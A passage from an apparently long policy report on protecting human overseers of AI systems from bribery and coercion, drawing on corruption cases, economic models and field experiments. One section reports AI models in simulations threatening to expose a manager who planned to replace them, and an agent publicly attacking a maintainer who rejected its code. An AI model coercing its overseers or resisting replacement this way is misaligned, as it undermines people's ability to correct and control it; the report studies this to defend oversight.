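| When did it start? | December 2024 | September 2024 | It identified the people involved early in 2025 |
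| Who took part? | A small number of people at overseas support sites | One TaskUs employee and an accomplice, who recruited others; team leaders and operations managers were complicit | Only two TaskUs employees stole data; criminals also targeted Coinbase's own staff and other suppliers |
| What did the criminals pay? | Cash, amount not given | $200 a photograph | It rejects the allegations as a whole |
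| Why did 226 people lose their jobs? | No explanation | TaskUs could not tell who was involved | It denies a wider infiltration |

The plaintiffs also allege that TaskUs fired the human resources team investigating the breach, as part of a "pattern of concealment". TaskUs calls the claims "entirely without merit" and was still asking the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, according to PacerMonitor's docket (2025). By then, Armstrong had announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, Bloomberg reported in *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

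The price of $200 per picture needs particular caution. According to the complaint, the main suspect sometimes photographed 200 accounts in a day. At that price, he or she would have made $40,000 in a day, or five to seven years' wages at the rates Fortune's source gave. Either the criminals spent extraordinary sums or they did not pay for every picture. But even one picture at $200 would have earned an agent 29% to 40% of a month's pay.

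These agents sold information, which a buyer can copy and use many times. Unlike AI overseers, they approved nothing and could not have stopped a machine. Several features of the case still apply to oversight. The agents already had legitimate access, like the overseers in Ditz and colleagues' threat model. The first step of the assessment would also have missed them, because they took no important decisions. An assessor should therefore list what each person can see as well as what they can decide. An AI overseer might be able to see the rules the system uses to flag cases, the results of unpublished tests or the names of other reviewers.

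The case also shows why step 2 requires two estimates. If the alleged price is right, the criminals paid $200 for a picture of an account, while Coinbase paid out about $4,500 for each affected customer. Some harm doesn't appear in Coinbase's financial accounts. The plaintiffs say some customers hired bodyguards because they feared kidnapping, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*.

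Months before the email arrived, Coinbase's monitoring had detected some of the agents opening records without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them. It concluded only after the email that the incidents belonged to one campaign. An employer that treats each corrupt overseer as an isolated disciplinary matter may make the same mistake, leaving the outside party free to approach the next person. In its *Notice of Data Breach* to customers, Coinbase promised to spend more on detecting insider threats and on simulated attacks to find weak points, and to open a new support centre in the United States.

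A crypto investigator told Fortune that low pay made the agents the weakest point in the chain. This is plausible, but the case alone can't confirm it because we can't compare these agents with better-paid ones who received the same offer.

### The Rotterdam customs officer

A Dutch customs officer had a job much closer to that of an AI overseer. Customs at the port of Rotterdam uses risk profiles to choose containers for inspection, and the officer, a selector in the pre-arrival department, decided which containers his colleagues would check and how. Kassa and Costa (2025), in *Corruption as a facilitator of drug trafficking in the port of Rotterdam*, report that he took bribes worth millions of euros from cocaine traffickers. In return, he gave them information about containers and the risk profiles, and kept certain shipments from being inspected. He sometimes falsely recorded a container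 as cleared, so the case combines a corrupt decision with record alteration.

In 2017, the Rotterdam district court sentenced a customs officer to 14 years in prison for involvement in two shipments, in November 2014 and April 2015, that together contained 3,400 kilograms of cocaine (NL Times, *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port*, 2017). The traffickers paid him 7.5% of the value of the drugs he let through (DutchNews, *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role in Rotterdam*, 2017). The drugs were therefore worth more than thirteen times the bribe, so an assessor who estimates the value of a decision from the size of known bribes will greatly underestimate it.

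He was also hard to notice. Of the 7.5 million containers that pass through the port each year, customs scanned about 40,000, or roughly one in 190, and opened about 6,500, according to 2019 figures cited by Kassa and Costa. A container that a selector quietly spared therefore looked like nearly all the others. Customs have since begun checking every container from Latin America. A moderator who sees only a small sample of what the software removes would be hard to notice for the same reason, which is a reason to include decisions not to act in the list in step 1.

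Other Dutch cases show that exposure extends beyond the person who currently holds the post. In one, a trafficker urged a customs official who had once worked in the pre-arrival department to return to it, find a contact there or apply for another post connected with scanning. He promised her €1 million for every successful job, and a printed list of the scanning staff later turned up at her home. In another case, traffickers reached an officer through his wife's brother. In a third, a trafficker approached an official's son, who then asked his mother for information about containers. Step 4 should therefore cover former holders of a post, colleagues who could move into it, and anyone with access to the staff list. Relatives matter too, but an employer can do little beyond warning staff that an approach may come through their family. The port already advises officials not to post photographs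 of their work on social media.

Kassa and Costa argue that tighter controls tend to move corruption to other people. One law enforcement official told them that criminals used to bribe the guard at the border barrier, but automation has made that guard irrelevant, and they now look for people with access to the systems and databases. If that is right, introducing an AI system removes some old targets but creates new ones among the people who can adjust or overrule it.

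The evidence for this argument is limited. Kassa and Costa draw on earlier research, court cases and five interviews, and court cases only include people whom the authorities caught. They also report a consensus that the risk of corruption is growing, but the official who described the guard at the barrier thought that corruption had changed and become more visible without increasing. One study they cite tested whether more effective enforcement makes officials more susceptible, but could not robustly confirm that it does. Repeating the assessment after each change in controls is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort.

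### Who applies the pressure

The value of a decision depends on who wants it, so an assessor should go through the list once for each kind of outside party. Criminals are the best documented. They often combine money with intimidation, and Kassa and Costa treat willing collusion and coercion as two ends of a continuum, with many cases in between. The head of Rotterdam's seaport police described officials who turned down repeated offers of money and then heard that someone knew where their children went to school. It is uncertain how often criminals go this far. One analysis of ten drug cases at the port found excessive violence less prominent than expected, while other research found that Dutch organised crime had become more violent and intimidated officials more.

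Criminals can also get one of their own people hired. Kassa and Costa call this infiltration and report documented examples of groups sending associates to police or customs training. Such a person needs no bribe or threat, so the cost model does not apply to them. The defender's best chance of stopping them is at recruitment or promotion.

Companies under review can influence overseers in ways that criminals can't, such as by offering a good job or bringing a well-funded lawsuit. A developer that pays for the evaluation of its own model may influence the evaluator without ever approaching them.

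Employers are easy to leave off the list of outside parties because they usually carry out the assessment themselves. In the benefits office, leaving a flag on an honest claim came last because criminals gain nothing from it. But if the AI system wrongly flags 200 honest claimants a year and the clerks leave every flag in place, the office saves €2.16 million. A director who has to cut spending might let the clerks know that people who clear many flags don't get their contracts renewed. Adding the employer to the list moves this decision from fourth place to near the top. The director is unlikely to add that entry, which is a good reason to give the assessment to someone outside the chain of command, such as an external auditor.

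Step 2 is difficult to apply to states, because a government may want a decision for reasons that have no market price. It might want a moderator to remove a critic's posts, or an operator to let a fault in a power grid go uncorrected. The assessor can rank these decisions by the harm to the victims and leave their value to the outsider blank. The same applies to armed groups. Facebook moderators in Kenya, for example, have reported threats from an Ethiopian rebel group.

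### AI systems as a source of pressure

Ditz and colleagues say the likely attackers include AI agents that try to evade oversight. The best-known evidence that an AI system might threaten a person comes from simulations that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. Models from several companies worked as assistants in a fictional firm. Some threatened to reveal damaging personal information about a manager after learning that he planned to replace them.

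No real person was at risk in these tests, and the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals. Anthropic said at the time that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. The tests showed that the models could produce a coherent threat without being asked, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary workplace. Developers have since replaced those models, so the 2025 rates are no guide to how often current models would do this.

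In February 2026, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language, reported that an AI agent had published an article attacking him by name after he rejected its code. He was deciding whether to accept an AI system's work, which is close to what an overseer does. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the agent's conduct came from the person who set it up.

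The article could influence the next maintainer who has to reject an agent's code, although it was not strictly a threat, because it came after the decision and nobody had announced it beforehand. In the reputation model of Dal Bó and colleagues, a party punishes early refusals so that later targets give in. The same effect can occur even if the agent does not intend it, since other maintainers can read the article and conclude that they might be treated the same way.

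Coercion by an AI system differs from deception in what the overseer knows. An overseer may approve a bad result in good faith because the system hid an error or gave a false explanation, whereas a threatened overseer may know exactly what is wrong and approve it anyway. Tests in which models mislead their supervisors are therefore not evidence that models will threaten them, and better tools for explaining a model's output would not help an overseer who is afraid of the model.

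An assessor can usefully ask what the AI system can find out about its overseers and whom it can contact. The system in the benefits office can only attach flags to claims, so it has no means of threatening a clerk. An AI agent that reads staff email and can publish online does have the means, and the assessor should record that access even if the agent has never misused it.

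## Setting pay, penalties and checks so that bribes do not pay

An employer that has ranked its decisions exposed to bribery can use three ordinary tools to protect them: salaries, penalties for misconduct, and checks that might uncover it. A simple formula for how these combine goes back to *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which is about people who enforce the law. Researchers have tested the idea on road builders, hospital purchasing, traffic police and students, but not on AI overseers.

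### The deterrence condition

Suppose someone offers a bribe b to an overseer who cares only about money. The overseer's job is worth R more to them than the next best one, counting all the years they expect to stay. If the employer discovers the bribe, which happens with probability q, the overseer loses the job and pays a fine F.

An overseer who accepts gains b and has a chance q of losing R + F. On average, accepting pays only if b is greater than q(R + F). This assumes that the overseer keeps the bribe even after discovery. If the authorities confiscate it, the overseer keeps it only with probability 1 − q, and accepting pays only if

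(1 − q)b > q(R + F), or b > q(R + F)/(1 − q).

The table works this out for R = $30,000 and F = $20,000.

| Detection probability q | Overseer refuses anything below, if they keep the bribe | The same, if discovery means confiscation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $5,000 | about $5,600 |
| 0.4 | $20,000 | about $33,300 |
| 0.9 | $45,000 | $450,000 |

Confiscation hardly matters when discovery is rare, but it matters a lot when discovery is likely.

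R is what a person would lose by being dismissed, not their salary. An evaluator who earns $200,000 and could earn the same elsewhere next month has an R close to zero, unless a dismissal for corruption would put off other employers. If a Coinbase support agent on $600 a month needed three months to find a similar job, R would be $1,800. With no fine and a detection probability of 0.1, that agent would refuse only bribes below $180, which is less than the alleged price of a single picture.

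Unlike in the basic "plata o plomo" model, pay matters here, because discovery ends the job.

In the invented benefits office, random assignment of flags meant that what one clerk could sell was worth at most about €36,000 a year. With the same R and F in euros, and confiscation, the condition implies that a 42% chance of discovery would make the clerk refuse even if the fraud ring offered everything it stood to gain. With a shared queue, what one clerk could sell would be worth €432,000, and the chance of discovery would have to be about 90%. An office that can't check much should therefore focus on splitting up the work.

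The condition is harder to satisfy because checks sometimes produce wrongful findings against honest overseers. If an honest overseer has a chance e of a wrongful finding, only the extra risk from taking the bribe deters them, and the limit falls to (q − e)(R + F). With e = 0.05 and q = 0.1, it drops from $5,000 to $2,500. This is a real problem in oversight, where a reviewer who disagrees with an approval often can't tell whether the overseer took a bribe or made an honest mistake.

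The other is that a person can only lose the same job once. Suppose a clerk clears 40 flags for money, each with a separate 10% chance of discovery, and the office acts on its findings only at the end of the year. The office has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one, but the clerk still has only $50,000 to lose. The clerk would do all 40 for about $1,230 each, compared with $5,000 for a single one. Fines that rise with every corrupt decision would reduce this discount, as would checking often enough to catch the clerk after the first few.

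### What higher pay can and cannot do

If q is zero, both limits are zero, whatever the values of R and F. An overseer who can't be caught risks nothing by taking a bribe, so a higher salary gives them no reason to refuse one. In this model, higher pay deters bribery only by increasing what an overseer loses if caught.

Checks are also often a cheaper way to raise the limit than higher pay. In the example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the limit from $5,000 to $10,000. To get the same result through pay, the employer would have to make the job worth another $50,000 to every overseer, including those who would never have taken a bribe.

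For very valuable decisions, the pay and fines needed to deter bribery become impractically large. A trafficker promised a Dutch customs official €1 million for each successful job. To make that offer unattractive at a detection probability of 0.4, R + F would have to reach €2.5 million if she could keep the money. Even if a fine of €500,000 could be collected, her job would have to be worth €2 million more than her next best one. Spread over twenty years, that is an extra €100,000 a year to deter one bribe. The traffickers could also offer more, since their cargo is worth many times the bribe. An employer in this position has to split up the decision instead.

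The same pay premium also deters bribery less as the overseer nears the end of the job. Becker and Stigler's model covers several periods and works backwards from the last. Suppose the bribe is $20,000, q = 0.4, and an overseer who is caught loses the bribe but pays no fine. The overseer must then have $30,000 to lose, so in the final year the job has to pay $30,000 more than the alternative. In the year before, the overseer already stands to lose next year's $30,000, so with interest at 5% an extra $1,400 or so is enough. The employer therefore saves money by paying the premium late, for example as a pension that a corrupt overseer forfeits. Becker and Stigler also considered requiring enforcers to post a bond that they lose if they misbehave. However, a moderator on a one-year contract is always in the final year, and few moderators could afford a bond.

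A large R also makes overseers easier to coerce, because the more they would lose by being dismissed, the more a manager can achieve by hinting at dismissal. Generous late pay protects the clinic's doctor against a vendor's bribe but makes the doctor easier for the business director to pressure. An employer that raises pay to deter bribes should also take the power to dismiss overseers away from managers who want them to decide differently.

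### Wages and audits in Buenos Aires hospitals

*The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) studied what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic, homogeneous supplies during a crackdown in 1996 and 1997. Because the goods were homogeneous, a high price was unlikely to reflect better quality. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose but stayed 10% below their level before the crackdown.

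Higher wages made no difference in the first phase, when staff could expect the most intense auditing. They were associated with lower prices later, when auditing was at an intermediate level. This fits the deterrence condition. Even a badly paid employee turns down an ordinary bribe when discovery is nearly certain, but when discovery is only possible, the decision can depend on how much the job is worth. However, this was not a randomised experiment, and hospitals that paid more may have differed in other ways.

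Evidence from elsewhere is much less consistent. *Money matters*, an article on public wages and corruption, describes the link between the two as surprisingly weak, with weak or no correlations across countries and contradictory results from smaller studies. Researchers also disagree on how to read the older work. The article lists a 2001 comparison of countries by Van Rijckeghem and Weder among the weak results, while others cite it as evidence that better-paid civil services are less corrupt.

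### The police pay rise in Ghana

In July 2010, Ghana doubled the salaries of its police, partly to stop officers taking bribes on the roads. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, 2016) studies the effect using unusually good data. A US-funded trade project had been asking long-haul truck drivers to write down every payment they made between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of neighbouring Burkina Faso. The records cover more than 2,100 trips and about 45,000 occasions for a bribe between 2006 and 2012.

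The project surveyed only drivers whose papers were in order, so the payments were probably not legitimate fines. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the change in police behaviour with the change among Ghanaian customs officers on the same road, whose pay had not doubled, and among officers in Burkina Faso.

The police took fewer bribes but larger ones, and drivers paid more in total over the journey. Officers spent 1.6 minutes longer arguing for a bribe at each stop, an increase of 19%, and the average bribe rose by 25–28%, or about a quarter of a dollar. The share of police stops at which a driver paid nothing rose from 10% to 19%. The comparison with Burkina Faso gave similar results, although the result for time spent arguing was statistically weaker.

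After their pay doubled, the police took larger bribes and put more effort into collecting them. This does not fit the deterrence condition, which predicts no change if officers had no fear of dismissal and less bribery if they had some. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise changed what officers felt they ought to earn. They credit the idea to Kofi, an Accra taxi driver, who told them the raise had made policemen "more important" people, who now needed the income of important people.

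That explanation is plausible, but the data on stops can't show what the officers were thinking. The officers were also demanding money from people who had done nothing wrong, whereas the vendor in the eye clinic is buying a decision that the doctor should not make. The case suggests that even a very large pay rise is a poor anti-bribery measure on its own, but not that paying moderators more will make them corrupt.

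Texas A&M University's Bush School (2023) also describes the doubling of salaries as ineffective overall, in its summary of a later programme that trained Ghanaian traffic officers in ethics. Nearly two years after the training, those officers were less willing to behave unethically. This doesn't show that they took fewer bribes on the road, but it is some evidence that an employer can influence what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions directly, and not only through money.

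### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

The best test of whether checks work is a randomised experiment in Java. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were each about to build a gravel road with roughly $8,800 of public money. The government audit agency normally examined about 4% of such projects. Some villages, chosen at random, learned after receiving the money but before starting construction that their project was certain to be audited. A few months into construction, auditors visited one of these villages in each subdistrict to show that the threat was real.

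Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the auditors. His engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and his team asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He used this to estimate what the road should have cost, and counted as missing the difference between that and what the village said it had spent. Some material always blows away or sinks in, so the team built four short test roads, with no theft, to measure that loss.

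On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, and the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that the savings more than covered the cost of the audits. Olken also encouraged villagers to do the checking by handing out hundreds of invitations to the public meetings on the accounts, in some villages with anonymous comment forms. He found no significant effect on overall losses, though the forms helped in some cases when schools distributed them, which kept village leaders from directing them to their supporters.

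Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of the money was still missing. The deterrence condition can explain this because q is the chance of discovery and punishment, not the chance of an audit. Most of what the auditors found was procedural, such as faulty paperwork, rather than proof of theft. If every decision is audited but the audits find usable proof only a tenth of the time, q is 0.1. Lagunes (2017) similarly argues that, in governments generally, gathering information on officials works only if the guilty also risk punishment.

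An AI company could easily make this mistake. Even if it re-examines every approval a moderator makes, the moderator has little to fear if the reviewer can only say "I would have decided differently". Whether reviewers can tell a corrupt decision from a poor one matters more than how many decisions they sample.

Prosecutions of village officials were rare in Indonesia, and much of the penalty seems to have been shame, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The penalty F therefore doesn't have to be a fine. None of the studies described here varied the size of the penalty on its own, so the case for heavier fines rests mostly on theory. A heavier penalty can also backfire when an overseer is acting under threat.

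Some of the corruption moved elsewhere. In audited villages, project officials gave more of the paid jobs to their relatives, which an audit of materials and wages would not catch. Kassa and Costa made a similar argument about the port of Rotterdam. A company that checks its moderators' decisions to restore posts should expect some of the pressure to move to decisions it doesn't check, such as leaving a report unread.

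Auditors might also take bribes. Olken notes that more monitoring could then just move money from one official to another, although the audits in his experiment did reduce losses. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that it matters a great deal who pays the auditor.

### Whether bribes work through greed or gratitude

The deterrence condition assumes that an overseer who is offered a bribe weighs the money against the risk. But a gift might also influence someone through their feelings. A doctor who has accepted a vendor's hospitality may want to return the favour, even if the vendor has no way to take anything back.

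In an experiment in Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen's *Bribery* (2019), two participants competed for a prize by writing jokes, and a third, the referee, chose the winner. The competitors could send the referee money. In one version, the referee kept only the winner's bribe. In another, the referee kept both bribes whoever won, so the referee gained nothing by favouring either side and a bribe could influence the choice only through gratitude.

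Bribes distorted the referee's decision when that decision determined which bribe the referee kept, but they had no influence when the referee kept both. Another experiment, in an Indian market, gave the same result. In these experiments, greed rather than a wish to reciprocate distorted the decisions.

The most dangerous payments are therefore those that depend on the decision. A bonus that a vendor pays for each accepted recommendation deserves more suspicion than a pen or a lunch that every doctor gets. Gifts still warrant some concern, because the referees dealt with strangers in a short game. A vendor who visits the same clinic for years can build a friendship with the doctor. The vendor can also hint that the gifts will stop if the doctor keeps overriding the recommendations, which makes the gifts depend on the decision too.

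The condition also leaves out conscience, so it understates how large a bribe many people would require. An overseer whose guilt would feel as bad as losing m refuses any bribe below q(R + F) + m if they keep the money. An employer can't observe m and needs to worry about the overseers for whom m is small.

### Punishing only one side of a bribe

Raising q is difficult when both people who know about a bribe have a reason to hide it. Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to the Indian government, proposed giving one of them a reason to report it. In *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe* (Basu, 2011), he limited the idea to "harassment bribes", which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund that an officer withholds until the taxpayer hands over cash.

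When the law punishes both sides, a taxpayer who has paid a bribe becomes the officer's accomplice and keeps quiet. Basu would punish only the officer and make the officer return the money. The taxpayer would then keep evidence of the payment and report it afterwards. The officer can foresee this, which should deter the officer from asking for a bribe.

In *The bribing game* (Dreze, 2011), the economist Jean Drèze objected that Basu had not explained how courts would tell harassment bribes from other kinds. He also worried that legal immunity would make paying bribes respectable, and that people would hesitate to report an official who might stay in office and make their lives difficult. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo analysed the proposal mathematically and concluded that its success depends on the quality of a country's institutions and on reporting being very easy.

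*Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea on 360 students in Hyderabad. Half played officials and half played citizens who were entitled to a service. If the official provided it honestly, each earned 500 rupees. The official could instead demand a bribe of up to 200 rupees. A citizen who refused ended up with only 50 rupees. A citizen who paid could keep quiet, which left a 5% chance of discovery, or report the bribe, which raised the chance to 40%.

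A caught official returned the bribe and ended up with 200 rupees. An official who got away with it had 450 rupees plus the bribe, since corruption cost both players 50 rupees at the outset. With these payoffs, demanding 70 rupees or more is profitable if the citizen is sure to keep quiet. If the citizen is sure to report, the bribe would have to exceed 250 rupees to be profitable, which is above the 200-rupee maximum. About 81% of citizens would have to report a 200-rupee demand to make it unprofitable on average.

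Under the usual rule of fining both sides, citizens chose to pay and report in 25% of their decisions. When only the official was liable, this rose to 59%, and the share of decisions to pay without reporting fell from 58% to 19%. The share of officials who demanded a bribe fell from 38% to 24%, though with so few participants this drop is only borderline statistically significant. Immunity did not noticeably change how many citizens refused to pay, which counts against Drèze's worry about respectability, at least among students in a single session.

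Abbink and colleagues then let officials retaliate. An official whom a citizen had reported, but who had escaped punishment, could spend 50 rupees to make that citizen lose 150. Officials gained nothing by doing this, but 44% of them did it. Citizens reported less often, and the share of officials demanding bribes returned to 38%, the same as when both sides were liable. In a final version, citizens also didn't get their money back, and 27% of officials demanded a bribe. This drop is odd, because citizens had less reason to report than before, but it may be chance, since each version had only 45 officials.

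The officials' choices in this experiment also support the point about conscience. In every version, at least 62% of them demanded nothing, although demanding the maximum was the most profitable choice on average in three of the four versions.

### Extorted bribes and bought decisions

Basu's proposal fits some abuses of AI oversight well. A moderator might ask a user for money to restore a post that the software removed by mistake, or a benefits clerk might want a share of the rent before clearing a wrongful flag. Both overseers are demanding payment for doing their jobs properly, and the victims would like to complain. A platform could promise that users who report such a demand won't lose their accounts, even if they have already paid. Given the Hyderabad results, it should also send those users' later cases to other moderators, because the moderator they reported could otherwise remove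 their next post.

Most of the bribes discussed so far are of the opposite kind, which economists call collusive. The vendor pays the doctor for a wrong decision, and the fraud ring pays the clerk to clear false claims. The payer gets something valuable and has no wish to report it, so immunity removes the payer's risk of punishment without producing a witness. Abbink and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu on bribes of this kind, in which punishing only the official led to more corrupt deals. An immune payer may also be able to make the official deliver by threatening to report the bribe.

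To apply a rule that protects people who pay overseers, investigators therefore need to ask whether an honest overseer would have made the same decision. If so, the payer was probably a victim. This is easy to judge for a tenant with a valid lease but much harder for a borderline post, so Drèze's objection applies here too. Where the answer is unclear, the platform can protect the person who reports the payment from retaliation without promising to forgive the payment.

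## Removing the overseer's financial ties to the people overseen

A developer that decides whether an evaluator gets more work can encourage a lenient evaluation without offering a bribe. Suppose an evaluation firm makes a profit of $100,000 on each review and expects six more reviews from the same developer. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing all that work from 10% to 60%, it lowers the firm's expected profit by $300,000. The developer doesn't have to say that future work depends on a lenient report, and an investigator looking for a corrupt payment would find only ordinary invoices.

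Under the deterrence condition, an overseer with a lot to lose is harder to bribe, provided that whoever can take the job away wants honest decisions. If the company under review controls what the overseer stands to lose, the same potential loss gives the overseer a reason to be lenient.

The most familiar tie is the fee a developer pays an evaluator. The evaluator may also hope for a job at the developer, or own shares that would lose value if a bad report delayed a product. The need for access to models can influence even an evaluator who takes no money, because testing the next model usually requires the developer's permission.

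Some evidence suggests that the prospect of future business affects credit ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also changed how a real market for auditors worked.

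### How factories in Gujarat hired their auditors

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up a system of environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit every year, and most of those in the study chose and paid a private firm to do it. The auditors visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

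The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a factory could shop around for a lenient auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

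Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories in two regions. For two years from 2009, about half of the factories, chosen at random, followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
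- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure false reporting, the researchers also needed to know the true pollution at factories under the old rules. Late in the second year, they sent the same colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same points in a sample of those factories. The factories' auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

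### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

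Some of that gap could be innocent, because factories knew the audit dates in advance. A few may have run more cleanly that day, and an honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than a surprise re-check. But this can't easily explain why the groups differed, since factories in both groups knew the dates.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. For airborne particles, 39% of audit readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks, so some auditors were still understating pollution. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at factories under the new rules than at factories under the old ones, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

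About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% for readings over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave factories slightly over the limit little reason to pollute less. An accurate report on an AI model may likewise change little if neither the developer nor a government will act on it.

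### Which part of the reform deserves the credit

The Gujarat experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so it can't establish that auditors serve whoever pays them.

The pay for accuracy has the best evidence of any single component, because it started a year later. Reported pollution had been falling at the factories under the new rules, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. This comparison was not randomised, so it relies on nothing else having changed at the same time. The evidence for re-checks is tentative. Firms that had recently had a reading re-checked were more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised a re-check could happen there too.

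There is no separate estimate of the effect of random assignment or of central payment. Reports improved in the first year, before the bonuses began, so some combination of the first three changes worked. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If nobody re-checks the readings, a factory can secretly pay its assigned auditor. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements, auditors have an incentive to invent them.

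If an AI company routed its evaluators' fees through a foundation and changed nothing else, it would be copying a part of the reform that nobody has shown to work alone. Rotating evaluators may not be enough either. Under the old rules, factories had to change auditors every three years, but the reports were still unreliable, presumably because the next auditor also wanted the factory's business.

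### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Outside evaluation of AI models looks a lot like the old system in Gujarat, because developers choose most of the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes safety claims about AI as resting entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes also test models.

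The evaluators have written a standard for this work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The main conditions on independence are these:

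- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2).
- The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy (2.3).
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (2.4). A checklist covers specific ones, such as equity stakes and staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.
- The evaluator must control the scope and methods of the evaluation and the way it presents the results.

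In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) add that the standard calls for enough time and computing power, and at least open-ended freedom to query the model.

None of this stops a developer from choosing and paying its evaluator. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to be consistent with AEF-1, allows Transluce to sell evaluations to developers as long as both sides disclose the payment, although Transluce says it has not yet done a paid one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, is stricter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings. That rules out a bonus for a favorable result, but an evaluator on a flat fee can still worry that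 an unfavorable result will lose them the next contract.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's idea of independence is far too weak. In November, Bak-Coleman argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the Forum's members rely on money and staff from the AI industry and from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety research. People involved in the project responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman reviewed the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and found it full of loopholes.

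The post opens with a hypothetical evaluator who used to work for the developer and gave his shares to his sister. Their father, whose charity funds the evaluator, invested in the developer. During the evaluation, the developer offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary. He fears that a bad report would lose him future evaluations. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

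The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts is broader than the checklist, however, and it matters when testing the objections.

| Objection | Relevant text of AEF-1 | Does the objection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent jobs and consulting escape notice | The checklist covers staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor | Yes for the checklist; the general duty may still apply |
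| So do pending job offers | The same question | Yes for the checklist; an offer is plainly a potential conflict under the general duty |
| A competitor may control the evaluator | Section 2.2 bars control by the developer only; 2.4(3) requires disclosure of a competitor's equity stake | Yes; readers would learn of the stake, but the standard would allow it |
| Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies | The general duty to disclose | Partly; much depends on what the evaluator considers relevant |
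| Developers can use future access as a lever | The conditions concern the evaluation under way | Yes |

The objection about jobs is the easiest to address. An evaluator with a job offer can truthfully answer "no" to the checklist question and must decide alone whether the offer counts as a conflict. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. EU rules for the scientific panel that advises on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), require experts to update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, and the EU's AI Office can dismiss those who don't. A similar rule in AEF-1 would cover an offer that arrives during an evaluation.

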